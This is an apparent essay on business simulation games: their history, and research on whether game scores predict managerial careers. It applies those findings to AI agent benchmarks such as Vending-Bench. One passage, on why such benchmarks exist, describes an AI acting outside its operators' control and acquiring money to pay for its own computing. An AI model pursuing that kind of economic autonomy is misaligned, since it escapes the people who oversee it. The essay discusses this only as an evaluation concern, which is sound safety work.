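# What management education's business simulations teach about evaluating long-horizon AI agents

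## What business games are and what it means for one to measure competence

In a business game, also called a business simulation, players run a company for several rounds while a mathematical model computes the results. The players are mostly students or managers in training. They usually work in small teams, each running one of several companies that compete in the same simulated industry. A total enterprise simulation covers all the main functions of a firm (marketing, production, finance and staffing). Other games cover a single function, such as marketing.

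Business schools have used business games since the 1950s, and researchers have long asked whether a high score shows managerial ability. People who build and test AI agents, which are AI models that use tools such as e-mail, search and payments to pursue a goal over many steps, now face the same question. Some tests score an agent by the money it makes running a simulated shop or vending machine.

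### One round, with invented numbers

Suppose three teams sell the same kind of desk lamp. Each quarter a team decides what to charge, how much to spend on advertising and how many lamps to make. A lamp costs $10 to make, and customers will buy 24,000 lamps in total this quarter.

The model divides those 24,000 sales among the companies in proportion to their appeal, which is the square root of a company's advertising budget divided by the square of its price. The square root gives advertising diminishing returns, since a company must quadruple its budget to double its appeal. Squaring the price makes customers sensitive to it. Team A spends $40,000 on advertising (square root 200) and charges $20 (square 400), so its appeal is 0.5. The three companies' appeals add up to 1.2, so Team A gets 0.5/1.2 of the sales, or 10,000.

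| | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $20 | $25 | $30 |
| Advertising | $40,000 | $62,500 | $72,900 |
| Lamps made | 8,000 | 8,000 | 7,000 |
| Appeal | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Lamps customers want | 10,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Lamps sold | 8,000 | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Revenue | $160,000 | $200,000 | $180,000 |
| Profit after production and advertising | $40,000 | $57,500 | $37,100 |

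Team B wins the round. Team A made the most attractive offer but ran out of lamps; with 10,000 in stock, it would have earned $60,000 and come first. Team B's result also depended on Team C's price. If Team C had charged $20 instead of $30, Team B would have sold about 6,100 lamps and made a profit of about $9,900 with the same decisions. The ranking reflects each team's judgment, its forecasting and the behavior of the competitors it happened to face.

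The teams then see their results and decide again. Real games work much the same way on a larger scale. *A Random-Strategy Criterion for Validity of Simulation Game Participation* (Dickinson and Faria, 1994) describes LAPTOP, a marketing game in which students run a computer maker and 32 decisions affect demand. Returns diminish there too. Once a company spends about $80,000 on broadcast advertising in a period, further spending has almost no effect. Decisions can also affect later periods. New salespeople may spend their first period in training and start selling only in the next, and the effects of promotion build up or fade over time. LAPTOP converts each period's profit into earnings per share, and the running total usually decides the final ranking. In the course that Dickinson and Faria studied, the game ran for eight periods and counted for 20% of a student's grade.

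### From management seminars to the classroom

Business games grew out of war games. *Developments in Business Gaming* (Faria, Hutchinson et al., 2009) traces the first one to Leningrad in 1932, where Mary Birshstein built an exercise around the assembly process at a typewriter factory to train managers to handle production problems. Her team produced more than 40 similar exercises before the Second World War interrupted the work. American business games began separately in 1955 with Monopologs, a RAND Corporation game in which players managed inventory for the US Air Force. In 1956 the American Management Association began using the Top Management Decision Simulation, the first widely known business game, in its management seminars. In 1957 the consulting firm McKinsey acquired its own game, and the University of Washington used another in a business policy course, the first known use in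 a university class. By one 1961 estimate, the United States had more than 100 business games, and over 30,000 executives had played them.

The foreword to *Business Games* (Acer, 1960), a State University of Iowa report, notes that business gaming already had "its supporters and its detractors" as a tool of management development.

Supporters of business games did at least see them widely adopted. *Business Simulation Games* (Faria and Nulsen, 1996) compares surveys of schools belonging to AACSB, the main American association of business schools. In 1962, 71.1% of the responding schools used a game in at least one course; by 1995 the figure was 97.5%. For the late 1980s, Dickinson and Faria give totals of over 200 games, nearly 9,000 teachers and more than 1,700 colleges. The number of teachers seems to be projected from a sample, since Faria and Nulsen report a projection of 8,755 from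 a 1987 survey. The school-level percentages also somewhat overstate how much games were used, because a school counts as a user if one course has a game. Only 27.7% of the individual teachers in the 1995 survey were using one.

Current use is harder to measure. *The Experiential Learnings of Two Career Academics* (Faria and Wellington, 2024) reports a 2014 survey in which 37.6% of 1,014 business teachers were using games. Only 3.4% of the people contacted replied, though, and teachers who use games had more reason to reply. Figures for single games are more reliable. According to Arnold (2022), nearly 50,000 students at more than 500 campuses had played The Business Strategy Game that year. Monroe University's *Monroe MBA Students Achieve Global Top 50 Rankings in GLO-BUS* describes a competition in that game that drew on more than 1,500 course sections. But Rogmans, in *Teaching with Business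 Simulation Games*, points out that many instructors have never taught with a game and that use in several disciplines is very low. There is still demand for training instructors, which AACSB's *Teaching with Business Simulation Games Workshop* (2026) provides.

### Why AI evaluators adopted the format

The first prominent AI version came from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine and scored them mainly on net worth at the end. Like business games, the simulator is built around a model of customer demand, which cuts sales when the agent sets its prices too high.

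Backlund and Petersson give two reasons for choosing a business. One is that it tests coherence in a long-horizon task, meaning one with hundreds or thousands of linked steps in which early choices affect later ones. Ordering stock, setting a price and paying a daily fee are each easy. If an agent can do all of them and the business still collapses after months of simulated trading, the agent probably cannot keep track of what it is doing over time. If the individual tasks were hard, the collapse could also come from a lack of skill, and the test could not distinguish the two causes.

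The other reason is that running the machine tests whether a model can acquire capital, which the paper calls "a necessity in many hypothetical dangerous AI scenarios". An AI system acting outside its operators' control would presumably have to pay for what it used, starting with computing power. The score is therefore relevant to economic autonomy, an agent's ability to earn, keep and use money without human help. Backlund and Petersson concede that developers who train their systems to do well on such a benchmark may strengthen the ability it is supposed to give warning of.

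Other groups have since taken up the format. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces its own benchmark, lists tests from the same year in which agents run a single online store, a cross-border shop, a supermarket, or up to four online stores that share a warehouse. All of them score the agent mainly by its accumulated economic outcome. *AutoVend* also notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed. Teachers who grade by earnings per share have the same difficulty.

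### Reading a correlation

Much of the evidence on whether game scores measure competence is reported as a correlation coefficient, *r*, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight-line relationship. To correlate game scores with salaries ten years later, for example, a researcher expresses each person's score and salary as distances from their respective averages, counted in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread). Multiplying the two distances for each person and averaging the products gives *r*. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. A rank correlation applies the same calculation to finishing positions.

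Suppose the correlation between game scores and salaries is *r* = 0.25. The best straight-line prediction for a player one standard deviation above average in the game is then a salary a quarter of a standard deviation above average. Squaring *r* shows that game scores account for about 6% of the variance in salaries (0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625), where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Predicting salaries from game scores, instead of guessing the average for everybody, would reduce the typical error by only about 3%. If the two measures follow a joint bell curve, roughly 58% of the players in the top half of the game would be in the top half of earners, against 50% by chance. A company choosing hundreds of trainees might find that useful, but it is very little to go on when judging one person.

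### Reliability, validity and transfer

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a test gives the same score or ranking. Wellington and Faria (1995), in *Are Good Simulation Performers Consistently Good?*, had 161 student teams play LAPTOP twice. Between rounds they changed the market settings and reshuffled the industries so that each new one had one team from every finishing position. The correlation between first-round and second-round rank was 0.44, which falls between medium (0.3) and strong (0.5) by the convention they cite. This is evidence against the losing student's complaint that the game is all luck, though first-round rank leaves about 80% of the variance in second-round rank unexplained.

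Transfer means applying an ability shown in one setting to another. The teams in that experiment played the same game both times and could have reused what had worked, so changing the game is a harder test. Wellington, Faria and Hutchinson (2007), in *Consistency of Participant Simulation Performance Across Simulation Games of Growing Complexity*, followed 189 students from an introductory marketing game into a more complex one in a later course. The rank correlation between their results in the two games was 0.135, or 0.176 with the ranks grouped into broader bands. An earlier study of 27 students had found 0.058. Wellington and colleagues conclude that luck is not a major factor in performance, but their correlations are weak support for that because they account for only 2% or 3% of the variance.

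The true correlation is probably somewhat stronger. Students who did badly in the first course were less likely to choose the second, which narrows the range of ability and lowers the observed correlation. Unreliable scores lower it too. The standard correction for this divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two games' reliabilities. If both games had a reliability of 0.44, a figure borrowed from the LAPTOP experiment for illustration, the corrected correlation would be between 0.3 and 0.4. Even then, most of what makes a student good at one game would not carry over to the next.

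Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability people say it measures. If a teacher treats profit in a marketing game as a sign of marketing knowledge, profitable players should know more marketing. *An Investigation of the Relationship Between Simulation Play, Performance Level and Recency* (Wellington and Faria, 1991) tested this on 389 students and found no relationship between game performance and exam scores after controlling for grade average. The choice of an exam may partly explain the result, since knowing the textbook and making good decisions could be different abilities. In that case, the profit score measures something other than textbook knowledge, and more research is needed to identify it.

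External validity is the degree to which results in a simulation hold outside it. For a business game, the obvious check is whether the students who won went on to better careers. The gaming literature often uses the term differently. Faria and Wellington, for example, use it to mean how well a game models the real industry, which is better called fidelity. A game might model the laptop market accurately and still rank students in an order unrelated to how they later perform as managers.

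Researchers in this field use the terms internal and external validity loosely. In *Are Good Strategy Decisions Consistently Good?* (2008), Wellington, Faria and Hutchinson copied the best decisions in a class into other simulated industries and showed that those decisions kept winning. They presented this as evidence of internal validity, which in this literature refers to whether players' decisions fit the game's own environment. In their retrospective, Faria and Wellington count the same experiment as evidence of external validity. But all of those industries were in the same game, so the experiment cannot show that anything holds outside it.

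### Three claims that rest on one score

People often use a single game score to support three different claims: that the player did well in this game, that the player understands business, and that the player would do well in a real firm.

Team B's $57,500 shows that it did best in its round of the lamp game. Whether it would do so again is a question of reliability, and there is some reason to doubt it, because Team B needed Team A to run short of stock. Claiming that Team B understands business requires evidence of construct validity, for instance that its members can explain why they chose a price of $25. Evidence that they would do well in a real firm, which is a question of external validity, has to come from real firms. Neither of these last two claims guarantees the other, since a student may understand pricing well but manage people poorly.

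Another complication in classrooms is that the score usually belongs to a team. Capsim, a publisher of business games, explains in its marketing material *For Higher Education* that the simulation scores each company, and advises teachers to add an individual assessment when they need to measure what each student can do alone. Capsim has an interest in saying so because it sells the assessments, but the point is sound.

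For an AI agent, the same three claims are that it made money in this simulator, that it can manage a long and complicated task, and that it could make money in the real economy. A company that takes a high score as proof of the third claim may hand its shop to an agent that cannot run it. A safety evaluator has more reason to worry about a misleadingly low score, because an agent that fails for reasons specific to the simulator might still be able to support itself in the real economy.

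## Follow-up studies: do good players have better careers?

Researchers have seldom studied whether the winners of a business game go on to better careers, because doing so takes years and former students are hard to trace. Nearly all the evidence comes from three studies, each of American business graduates about five years after they played.

### Three groups of graduates

In *External Validation*, Norris and Snyder (1981; journal version 1982) sent questionnaires to 100 people who had played The Executive Game in teams during a final-year business policy course, and 54 replied. The game is a fairly simple simulation of a whole firm. The instructor had graded their play mainly on the company's final return on investment (profit as a share of the money put into the company), with some credit for taking part. Norris and Snyder sorted the players into five ranks and compared the ranks on promotions,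 percentage salary increase since the first job, and the number of levels between the graduate and the chief executive. They found no significant differences on any of these measures, even after allowing for students' grades.

If the true correlation between game results and later success were 0.25, a study of 54 people would miss it more than half the time. Team play makes a relationship even harder to detect, because a good player on a bad team gets a bad score. Counting levels below the chief executive is also a flawed measure of success, because graduates in big organizations have more levels above them, however well they are doing.

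Wolfe and Roberts (1983), in *A Longitudinal Study of the External Validity of a Business Management Game*, avoided the team problem by studying 142 final-year students who each ran a company alone. Each student faced seven competitors for ten weekly rounds of a more complex game, The Business Management Laboratory. The results counted for 55% of the course grade, so the students had good reason to try. Five years later, 82 of them reported on their salaries, promotions and job satisfaction.

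In the paper's tables, the correlations between game results and career success all have minus signs. This is because Wolfe and Roberts coded first place as 1 and last place as 8, so better players have lower numbers. A negative correlation between finishing position and salary means that the better players earned more. With the signs reversed, the correlations for game earnings look like this, next to those for grades in the student's main subject:

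| Outcome after five years | Game earnings | Grades in main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | 0.249 | 0.254 |
| Percentage salary increase | 0.207 | 0.252 |
| Promotions | 0.197 | 0.020 |
| Job satisfaction | 0.176 | 0.143 |

In the paper, game earnings had statistically significant correlations only with salary and job satisfaction. With 82 people, the 95% confidence interval for the salary correlation runs from about 0.03 to 0.44. The observed correlation would place about 58% of the top half of players in the top half by salary, as in the earlier example with *r* = 0.25. That share would be 51% at the low end of the interval and 65% at the high end. The game could therefore predict future salary moderately well or hardly at all.

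The sample size is somewhat uncertain. Wolfe and Roberts mark the correlation between return on equity in the game and salary, 0.276, as significant at the 0.001 level. Among 82 people, however, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about 1.2% of the time, well above the 0.1% that level allows. A sample close to the original 142 would fit the stated level. Their later paper also gives a retention rate of 80.4% for this study, but 82 out of 142 is about 58%. If all 142 students had supplied salaries, the interval for game earnings would narrow to between 0.09 and 0.40, which is still wide.

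The two studies conflict less than Norris (1986) suggested in *External Validity of Business Games*, which reviewed both and concluded that their results were in conflict. Both studies measured promotions and percentage salary increases, and neither found a significant relationship between those outcomes and game results. Wolfe and Roberts found the clearest link between game results and salary level, which Norris and Snyder did not measure.

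Wolfe and Roberts published a journal article on the same students in 1986. As they later summarized it, return on investment in the game predicted salary, cumulative profit predicted salary increases, and return on equity predicted promotions. Each outcome was linked to a different score, and some such links will appear by chance when researchers compare several scores with several outcomes. The link to salary deserves more weight than the other two because it was about equally strong for every score in the 1983 paper.

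In the third study, *Peer Group Indicators of the External Validity of Business Games* (1992; journal version 1993), Wolfe and Roberts went back to using teams. They randomly assigned 159 students to companies of four or five people, using the same game and grading rules. After the game, all players ranked their teammates on seven points, including economic contribution, leadership, influence on decisions and likely career success. Wolfe and Roberts then surveyed the students twice a year for five years and lost only 17 of them. A student's average ranking correlated 0.32 with promotions and 0.22 with income. It had no relationship with job satisfaction, although game earnings had predicted satisfaction in the earlier study.

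With 142 people, the confidence interval for promotions runs from about 0.16 to 0.46, so this relationship is unlikely to be due to chance. But it concerns teammates' opinions. None of the published correlations involve the companies' profits, so they cannot show whether winning the game predicts anything. They suggest that people who spend ten weeks making decisions together learn something about each other that matters later, though another demanding group project might have revealed it just as well. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent would be a reviewer's judgment of how the agent made its decisions, rather than how much money it had at the end.

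Later research has added little. In 2008, Wellington and colleagues cited only the two studies by Wolfe and Roberts as career follow-ups, and left out the study that found nothing. Kiss and Schmuck (2020), in *A Longitudinal Study of Skills and Attitudes*, looked at the long-term effects of two business games in Pécs, Hungary, but they studied the skills and attitudes that the games convey, not whether the winners had better careers.

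### How much the game adds to grades

Universities and employers can already see a student's grades, so a game score is useful to them only if it predicts something that grades don't. In the 1983 study, game earnings correlated 0.435 with grades in the main subject. Good students tended to be good players, so some of the link between game earnings and salary must come from whatever produces good grades.

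The published correlations are enough to work out how much. Let *g* be the correlation between game earnings and salary (0.249), *m* the correlation between grades and salary (0.254), and *c* the correlation between game earnings and grades (0.435). The share of the variance in salaries that the two predictors explain together is

R² = (*g*² + *m*² − 2*gmc*) / (1 − *c*²) = (0.0620 + 0.0645 − 0.0550) / (1 − 0.1892) = 0.088

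The subtraction in the numerator avoids counting the overlap between the game and grades twice. Together, the game and grades explain about 9% of the variance. Grades alone explain 6.5%, so the game adds between 2 and 3 percentage points.

Even that small addition is uncertain. Among students with equal grades, the correlation between game earnings and salary would be about 0.16, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.36 for 82 people. A study would need about 300 graduates to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation that weak.

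However, grades add only 2 to 3 points to what the game explains, so ten rounds of a game predicted salary about as well as several years of grades in the student's main subject. Wolfe and Roberts called the game's long-term impact remarkable, given that it took up about half the teaching in one course out of more than 40. But the correlation can only show that good players went on to earn more. It can't show that playing had an impact, because every student in the study played the game and there was nobody to compare them with.

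Wolfe and Roberts report a regression that explains 38.2% of the variance in salary, much more than 9%. Its predictors are grades in the main subject, game earnings, and the English score on the ACT, an American college admission test. It is hard to see how these explain so much, since English scores had almost no correlation with salary (−0.027) and would have to contribute indirectly.

This can happen. Suppose some students get good grades because they write well, and employers do not pay extra for good writing. The English score would then help identify which good grades to discount, even though it does not predict salary by itself. But given the other published correlations, English scores would need to correlate about 0.9 with game earnings for this effect to bring the total to 38.2%. The paper does not give that correlation, and the strongest one it reports between any ACT score and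 any grade average is only 0.387. If the correlation between English scores and game earnings were between 0 and 0.5, the three predictors would explain 9% to 12%.

The regression may have covered fewer students. The paper reports a correlation of 0.251 (ignoring the sign) between English scores and promotions but does not mark it as significant. With 82 people it would have been significant, which suggests that ACT scores were available for about 60 students or fewer. Wolfe and Roberts also used stepwise regression, which tries many possible predictors and keeps those that fit best. In a small group, some predictors will fit well by luck.

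A misprint is also possible. If 0.382 is the multiple correlation R, then R² is about 15%, which is much closer to what is possible given the other figures. But the same table gives 7.7% for job satisfaction, and 0.077 cannot be a multiple correlation because game earnings alone correlated 0.176 with satisfaction. The published numbers are not enough to tell whether there was a misprint, but 9% is the safer estimate for grades and game earnings because it follows directly from the correlations.

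The second study has a similar discrepancy. Peer rankings correlated at 0.32 with promotions and 0.22 with income, so they explain about 10% of the variance in promotions and about 5% in income. Wolfe and Roberts report 27% and 20% from their regressions. Those regressions may have included other predictors, in which case the larger figures include variance explained by those predictors too.

### What could hide or inflate the relationship

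All three studies relied on graduates to report their own success. Norris considered this a significant weakness and recommended performance appraisals, ratings by supervisors and independent checks on salaries. Wolfe and Roberts replied that confidentiality made such records impossible to get. As a partial check, they asked people in the second study to recall their salary from the year before and compared the answers with what the same people had reported at the time. The correlation was 0.66.

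Some of that disagreement comes from bad memory, and the test would miss anyone who lied consistently. If we still treat 0.66 as the reliability of the salary figures, and assume the first study's figures were no more reliable, correcting for this error would raise the correlation between game earnings and salary from 0.249 to about 0.31 (0.249 divided by the square root of 0.66). The game scores in that study came from a computer, so careless or dishonest salary reports would probably have weakened the correlation more often than strengthened it.

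The correction estimates how well the game predicts a graduate's actual salary. It doesn't remove the effect of luck on the game score, because an employer would have to use the score with that luck included. Students usually play once per course, but someone evaluating an AI agent can run it through the same simulation many times and average the results to reduce the effect of luck.

Differences between careers are harder to correct for. In the second study, graduates in accounting and information systems appeared to start on higher salaries than those in marketing and management. The graduates were also spread across the United States and several other countries, with different labor markets and living costs. Forty-one returned to school, mostly for an MBA or a law degree, and a graduate who has just left law school may look unsuccessful if judged by five-year salary.

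Most of this is noise, which would hide a real relationship, but career choice could also create a misleading one. If students who are good with numbers win the game and then go into accounting, the winners will have higher starting salaries even if they are no better at managing. None of the three studies was large enough to compare people within one profession, as Norris suggested future studies should do.

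Dropout is another concern. In the first Wolfe and Roberts study, 35 students had moved without leaving a usable address and 25 did not reply. Wolfe and Roberts report a "true response rate" of 82.4%, but that seems to count the people they could not find as respondents. Of the 107 they could reach, 77% answered. They found no significant differences between those who answered and those who did not, but they could compare the groups only on what they already knew about the missing people. The least successful graduates may still have been the least willing to report a salary.

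The students were also alike in ability, which lowers correlations, a problem psychologists call restriction of range. Height matters a great deal in basketball, but among professional players, nearly all of whom are tall, it may have little to do with who scores most. Everyone in these studies had been admitted to a university and had nearly finished a business degree, so the group probably included few people with very little aptitude for business.

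A standard correction for this would raise the correlation from 0.249 to 0.36 if game scores varied 1.5 times as much among everyone who might apply for a management job as they did among the students. But nobody has measured that ratio, and it depends on the decision at hand. An employer choosing between business graduates needs to know how well the game separates them, so the uncorrected figure is roughly the right one. Similarly, an AI benchmark might distinguish strong models from weak ones very well but be little help in predicting which of the five strongest would do best in a real business.

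### Assessment centers and simulated companies

Employers and psychologists have collected much more evidence on other ways of predicting job performance. The closest to a business game is the assessment center, in which trained observers rate candidates on several exercises. A typical exercise is the in-basket, where the candidate works through a manager's letters and messages under a time limit. Some assessment centers also include a business game.

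For years, the standard summary of how well such methods work was a 1998 review by the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022) that many of its figures were too high because researchers had overcorrected for restriction of range. They explain the mistake in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023). Some studies test job applicants and later measure how those hired perform. If the employer picked the best scorers, their scores vary much less than those of all the applicants, and the correction should be large. But about 80% of studies test people who already have the job and were hired on other grounds. The correction for these studies should usually be small, but researchers had been applying the large one.

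| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Later update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | |
| Assessment center | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.33 |
| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.23 |

These are correlations with overall job performance, corrected for errors in measuring that performance and, where there is a sound basis for it, for restriction of range. Sackett and colleagues advise against correcting for restriction of range without such a basis, which is a good reason not to rely much on the 0.36 above.

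The business game's correlation with salary is 0.31 after correcting for errors in the salary reports, close to the assessment center's 0.33 correlation with job performance, but it rests on weaker evidence. It comes from a single class of students and has a very wide interval. The assessment center figure averages many studies, though the correlation varies by setting. Based on the 2022 figures, it would be above 0.17 in about nine settings in ten.

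A fair comparison would give both tests to the same people and follow them up in the same way. *Assessment Centers Versus Cognitive Ability Tests* (Sackett, Shewach and Keiser, 2017) compared those two methods this way, using 17 samples in which the same people had taken both. Its results challenged the accepted view that ability tests predict performance better. Nobody has yet done the same for business games.

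The methods at the top of the revised ranking tend to be specific to one job. For example, a work sample test for a welder involves welding. This may help explain why games predict careers so weakly, since a total enterprise simulation samples the work of a chief executive, and hardly any graduate has that job five years later. Norris and Snyder suspected this. Wolfe and Roberts noted that only a few people in their second study had reached middle management by then, while four others ran their own small firms. An AI agent that moves from a simulated vending machine to a real one keeps the same job, so its score could predict later performance better than a student's does.

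Psychologists in Germany have tested working people with a simulated company called the Tailorshop. The player runs a small shirt manufacturer for 12 simulated months, making decisions such as how many workers to employ and how much to spend on advertising, and tries to make the company as valuable as possible. Danner, Hagemann and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Performance in Dynamic Decision Making*, gave it to 158 employees from the Heidelberg area. Their average age was 43, and few were managers. The researchers scored each player by the total change in the company's value, which gives the same ranking as final value because all companies start with the same value. They also counted the months in which the value rose, excluding the first month.

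| Score in the Tailorshop | Supervisor's rating | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Total change in company value | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Number of months with a rise | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Only the 0.19 is statistically significant. When Danner and colleagues controlled for intelligence, it rose slightly to 0.22. Funke, Fischer and Holt (2017), in *When Less Is Less*, cite a second study in which the corresponding figure was 0.29, and conclude that the Tailorshop may predict success at work slightly better than a newer family of shorter, simpler problem-solving tests. Funke and Holt also worked on the Heidelberg study, and all three helped develop both kinds of test.

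With 158 people, correlations of 0.15 and 0.19 are practically the same, so they don't show that counting good months is a better way to score a company than looking at its final value. Danner and colleagues put the reliability of the monthly count at 0.96, but this is probably too high, because months in the same run depend on each other. As Funke and colleagues point out, a player could in principle set the company up perfectly in the first month, do nothing afterwards, and still get full marks for every later month.

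More surprisingly, the two scores correlated at only 0.13, so the players whose companies gained the most value were often not the ones whose companies grew steadily. Part of the reason was that seven of the 158 players had at least one month far out of line with everyone else's. When Danner and colleagues capped those months, the correlation between the total change in value and an intelligence test doubled from 0.19 to 0.38. The correlation with another test of decision-making rose from 0.03 to 0.24, while the one with supervisors' ratings barely moved, from 0.15 to 0.14. Vending-Bench ranks AI agents by net worth, which is similar to final company value, so a few extraordinary months could decide an agent's score there too.

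## Comparison experiments: managers, students and random decisions

A comparison experiment takes an afternoon or a semester, rather than the five years needed to follow graduates. The researcher picks two kinds of player who should differ in skill, has both play the same game, and checks whether their scores differ as expected.

One such comparison sets experienced managers against novices. The managers should score higher if the game measures management skill. The other sets students against a null strategy, a way of playing that needs no skill, such as making random decisions or doing nothing. The students should win if the score depends on thinking. A game could pass the second test but fail the first if students easily beat random decisions and managers do no better than students. Such a game would measure some ability, though probably not one that people acquire by managing.

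A failed comparison is harder to interpret. Managers might do badly because the game is unrealistic, because they are not used to its screens and reports, or because years in the job have not made them good at it.

### Managers against students

Babb, Leslie and Van Slyke published an early study involving executives in 1966, but two later summaries, both co-written by Faria, disagree about what it compared. Dickinson and Faria list it among studies that related executives' results in a game to their real-world performance, and say that these studies generally supported the games. Wellington and Faria, writing a year later, list it among comparisons of the personality traits of successful players and successful executives. They credit Wolfe (1976) with a similar comparison of decision-making styles, and report that the two groups were alike in both respects. If the second description is right,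 the 1966 study is weak evidence, because many people with an executive's personality are not good executives.

*Is the Computerized Business Simulation Relevant?* (Markulis, 1983) describes a one-day workshop for 54 business professionals in New York State. In teams of five or six, they ran competing shoe companies in DECIDE, a game used in university economics courses. About 70% returned a questionnaire afterwards. Of those, 69% rated the game highly similar to real business decisions and 73% found it highly useful, compared with 80% of students in an earlier survey. Both groups became more confident and less frustrated as play went on.

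But Markulis compared the opinions of the professionals and the students, not their results, so we can't tell from the study whether the professionals played better. The professionals' opinion of the game's realism carries some weight, because they knew what real decisions were like.

*Success and Failure of Experts and Novices* (Edelstein, 2013) contains the most useful comparison of scores. Each player ran CHOCO FINE, a simulated chocolate factory in Vienna with more than 1,000 linked variables, developed by the psychologist Dietrich Dörner. They controlled production, advertising, market research and ten sales representatives. After 30 minutes of practice, they played for about two hours, and most got through about 19 of the 24 simulated months. Edelstein therefore compared players' money at month 19, and also over longer stretches of the game.

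| | Small-business owners | Business students | Psychology students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 28 | 50 | 72 |
| Average age | 47 | 25 | 24 |
| Women | 82% | 30% | 78% |

The owners finished with the most money, followed by the business students and then the psychology students. Over months 13 to 19, the owners' lead over the psychology students was statistically significant (*p* = 0.01, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 100 experiments). The owners' lead over the business students (*p* = 0.14) and the business students' lead over the psychology students (*p* = 0.25) were not significant.

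A player's group accounted for about 7% of the variance in money at month 19. That is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.26, close to the correlation between game earnings and salary in Wolfe and Roberts's first follow-up. The experiment was too small to settle whether owners beat business students. With groups of 28 and 50, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

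It is also unclear whether business experience produced the owners' lead. They were more than 20 years older than the students, and Edelstein counted them as experts because they owned businesses, which is weak evidence of how well those businesses were doing. The month-19 comparison also seems to cover only about 129 of the 150 players. If the others were slow players who ran out of time, the comparison leaves out some of the most careful people.

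The owners did play differently. They spent more time on the first two months than the psychology students did, and less money on market research in the early months than either group of students. They also more often changed their advertising and moved or replaced sales representatives. Edelstein had expected some of these differences, but had predicted that experts would spend more on research and change their advertising less.

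These differences in behavior are not good evidence of managerial skill, because they had little correlation with how much money players made. Across all players, the correlation with money at month 19 was 0.02 for time spent on the first two months, 0.01 for total research spending and −0.04 for changes of sales representatives. The strongest correlation, 0.17 for advertising changes, fell just short of significance and would explain about 3% of the variance. The owners earned more money, but most of the behavior that Edelstein measured does not seem to explain why.

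*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) gives the results of 249 MBA students as context for AI models' scores in a business game, and calls the comparison imperfect. If experienced owners do better than students, a model could beat the student average and still do worse than a competent owner.

### Students against random decisions

Dickinson and Faria wanted to know whether students' decisions in LAPTOP, the computer-marketing game, were any better than chance. Their random-strategy criterion compares student companies with a company that nobody runs. They applied it to 660 students in an introductory marketing course, in these steps:

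1. They put the students in 165 companies of four people each and grouped the companies into 55 industries of three. To each industry they added a fourth company, which would make its decisions at random.
2. In each period, they looked up the highest and lowest value that the three student companies had chosen for each numerical decision. The random company's value was a random number between the two. If the students' prices ran from $1,200 to $2,000, for example, every price in that range was equally likely.
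3. For decisions with a fixed set of options, such as the type of advertising message, they picked an option at random.
4. The game then computed results for all four companies. The random company kept its stock, finances and sales-force morale from one period to the next, as the student companies did.
5. After eight periods, they compared the companies' earnings per share.

The second step makes this a fairly demanding test. LAPTOP accepts any price up to $9,999, but no one buys at prices above about $3,000. A company that chose at random from the full range would often sell nothing, and beating it would prove very little. The random company stays within the students' range, so it avoids absurd decisions and benefits from what the students have learned. If the students all discover that a certain level of advertising is wasteful, the random company stops spending that much too.

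The random company's decisions are unconnected. In the lamp game from the first section, suppose a random company happened to charge $20 like Team A, and to spend $72,900 on advertising and make 7,000 lamps like Team C. Each number worked for the team that chose it, but together they produce a loss of $2,900, because the company pays to attract far more customers than it can serve and earns only $10 on each lamp. The random company also cannot respond to a competitor, learn from its mistakes or plan ahead.

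| Period | Student companies: average earnings per share | Random companies: average earnings per share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$0.62 | −$0.52 |
| 2 | $0.57 | −$0.20 |
| 4 | $2.14 | $0.95 |
| 6 | $5.06 | $3.52 |
| 8 | $7.77 | $5.96 |
| All eight periods | $25.70 | $16.31 |

The student companies did slightly worse in the first period and better in every later one. Over the whole game they earned 58% more, a difference that chance would rarely produce (*p* = 0.011 on a one-sided test). The evidence is a little less clear period by period, since the overall test across all eight periods gave *p* = 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

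Dickinson and Faria also counted individual match-ups. Each random company was compared with three student companies in each of eight periods, which makes 1,320 match-ups, and the student company earned more in 61.8% of them. Leaving out the first two periods, when the students were still getting used to the game, raises the share to 64.4%. Both percentages are shares of single-period match-ups, and the paper does not report how many student companies beat their random rival over the whole game.

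By chance, the student company would win half the match-ups, so 61.8% is a modest advantage. At that rate, the random company's average rank was about 2.9 out of four, compared with 2.5 for a company as good as the students'. It was common for a student company to lose to random decisions in a given period.

The students' advantage also shrank in relative terms. They earned more than twice as much as the random companies in period 4 but only 30% more in period 8, although the gap in dollars was larger by then. One likely reason is that the random companies drew on the decisions of increasingly experienced students. The companies may also have grown with the market, which would raise earnings regardless of skill.

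### Simple strategies

Beating random decisions shows that a player's choices fit together better than random ones, but not that the player thought much about them. Kenneth Goosen, who has designed and published business games, tested this by running a game in a laboratory with set strategies instead of students' decisions. He reports in *A Critical Examination of the "Experiential" Premise Underlying Business Simulation Usage* (Goosen, 2002) that some of these strategies ranked a company near the top, even though a team could follow them without analyzing the market or planning ahead.

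This is weaker evidence than Dickinson and Faria's, because the paper summarizes an unpublished study in words and gives no rankings or number of runs. It is also unclear how Goosen chose the strategies. Anyone who tries enough strategies will find a few that do well, and can then say they required no analysis. A fair test would use a simple strategy chosen in advance and run it in several industries.

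Green and Faria (1995), in *Are Good Strategies Consistently Good?*, provide part of that test. They found that strategies that succeeded in one simulated industry also succeeded in another, so at least some winning strategies work against more than one set of competitors. But this also suggests that a good score can come from the strategy alone, since someone given a winning strategy could do well in the new industry without knowing why it worked.

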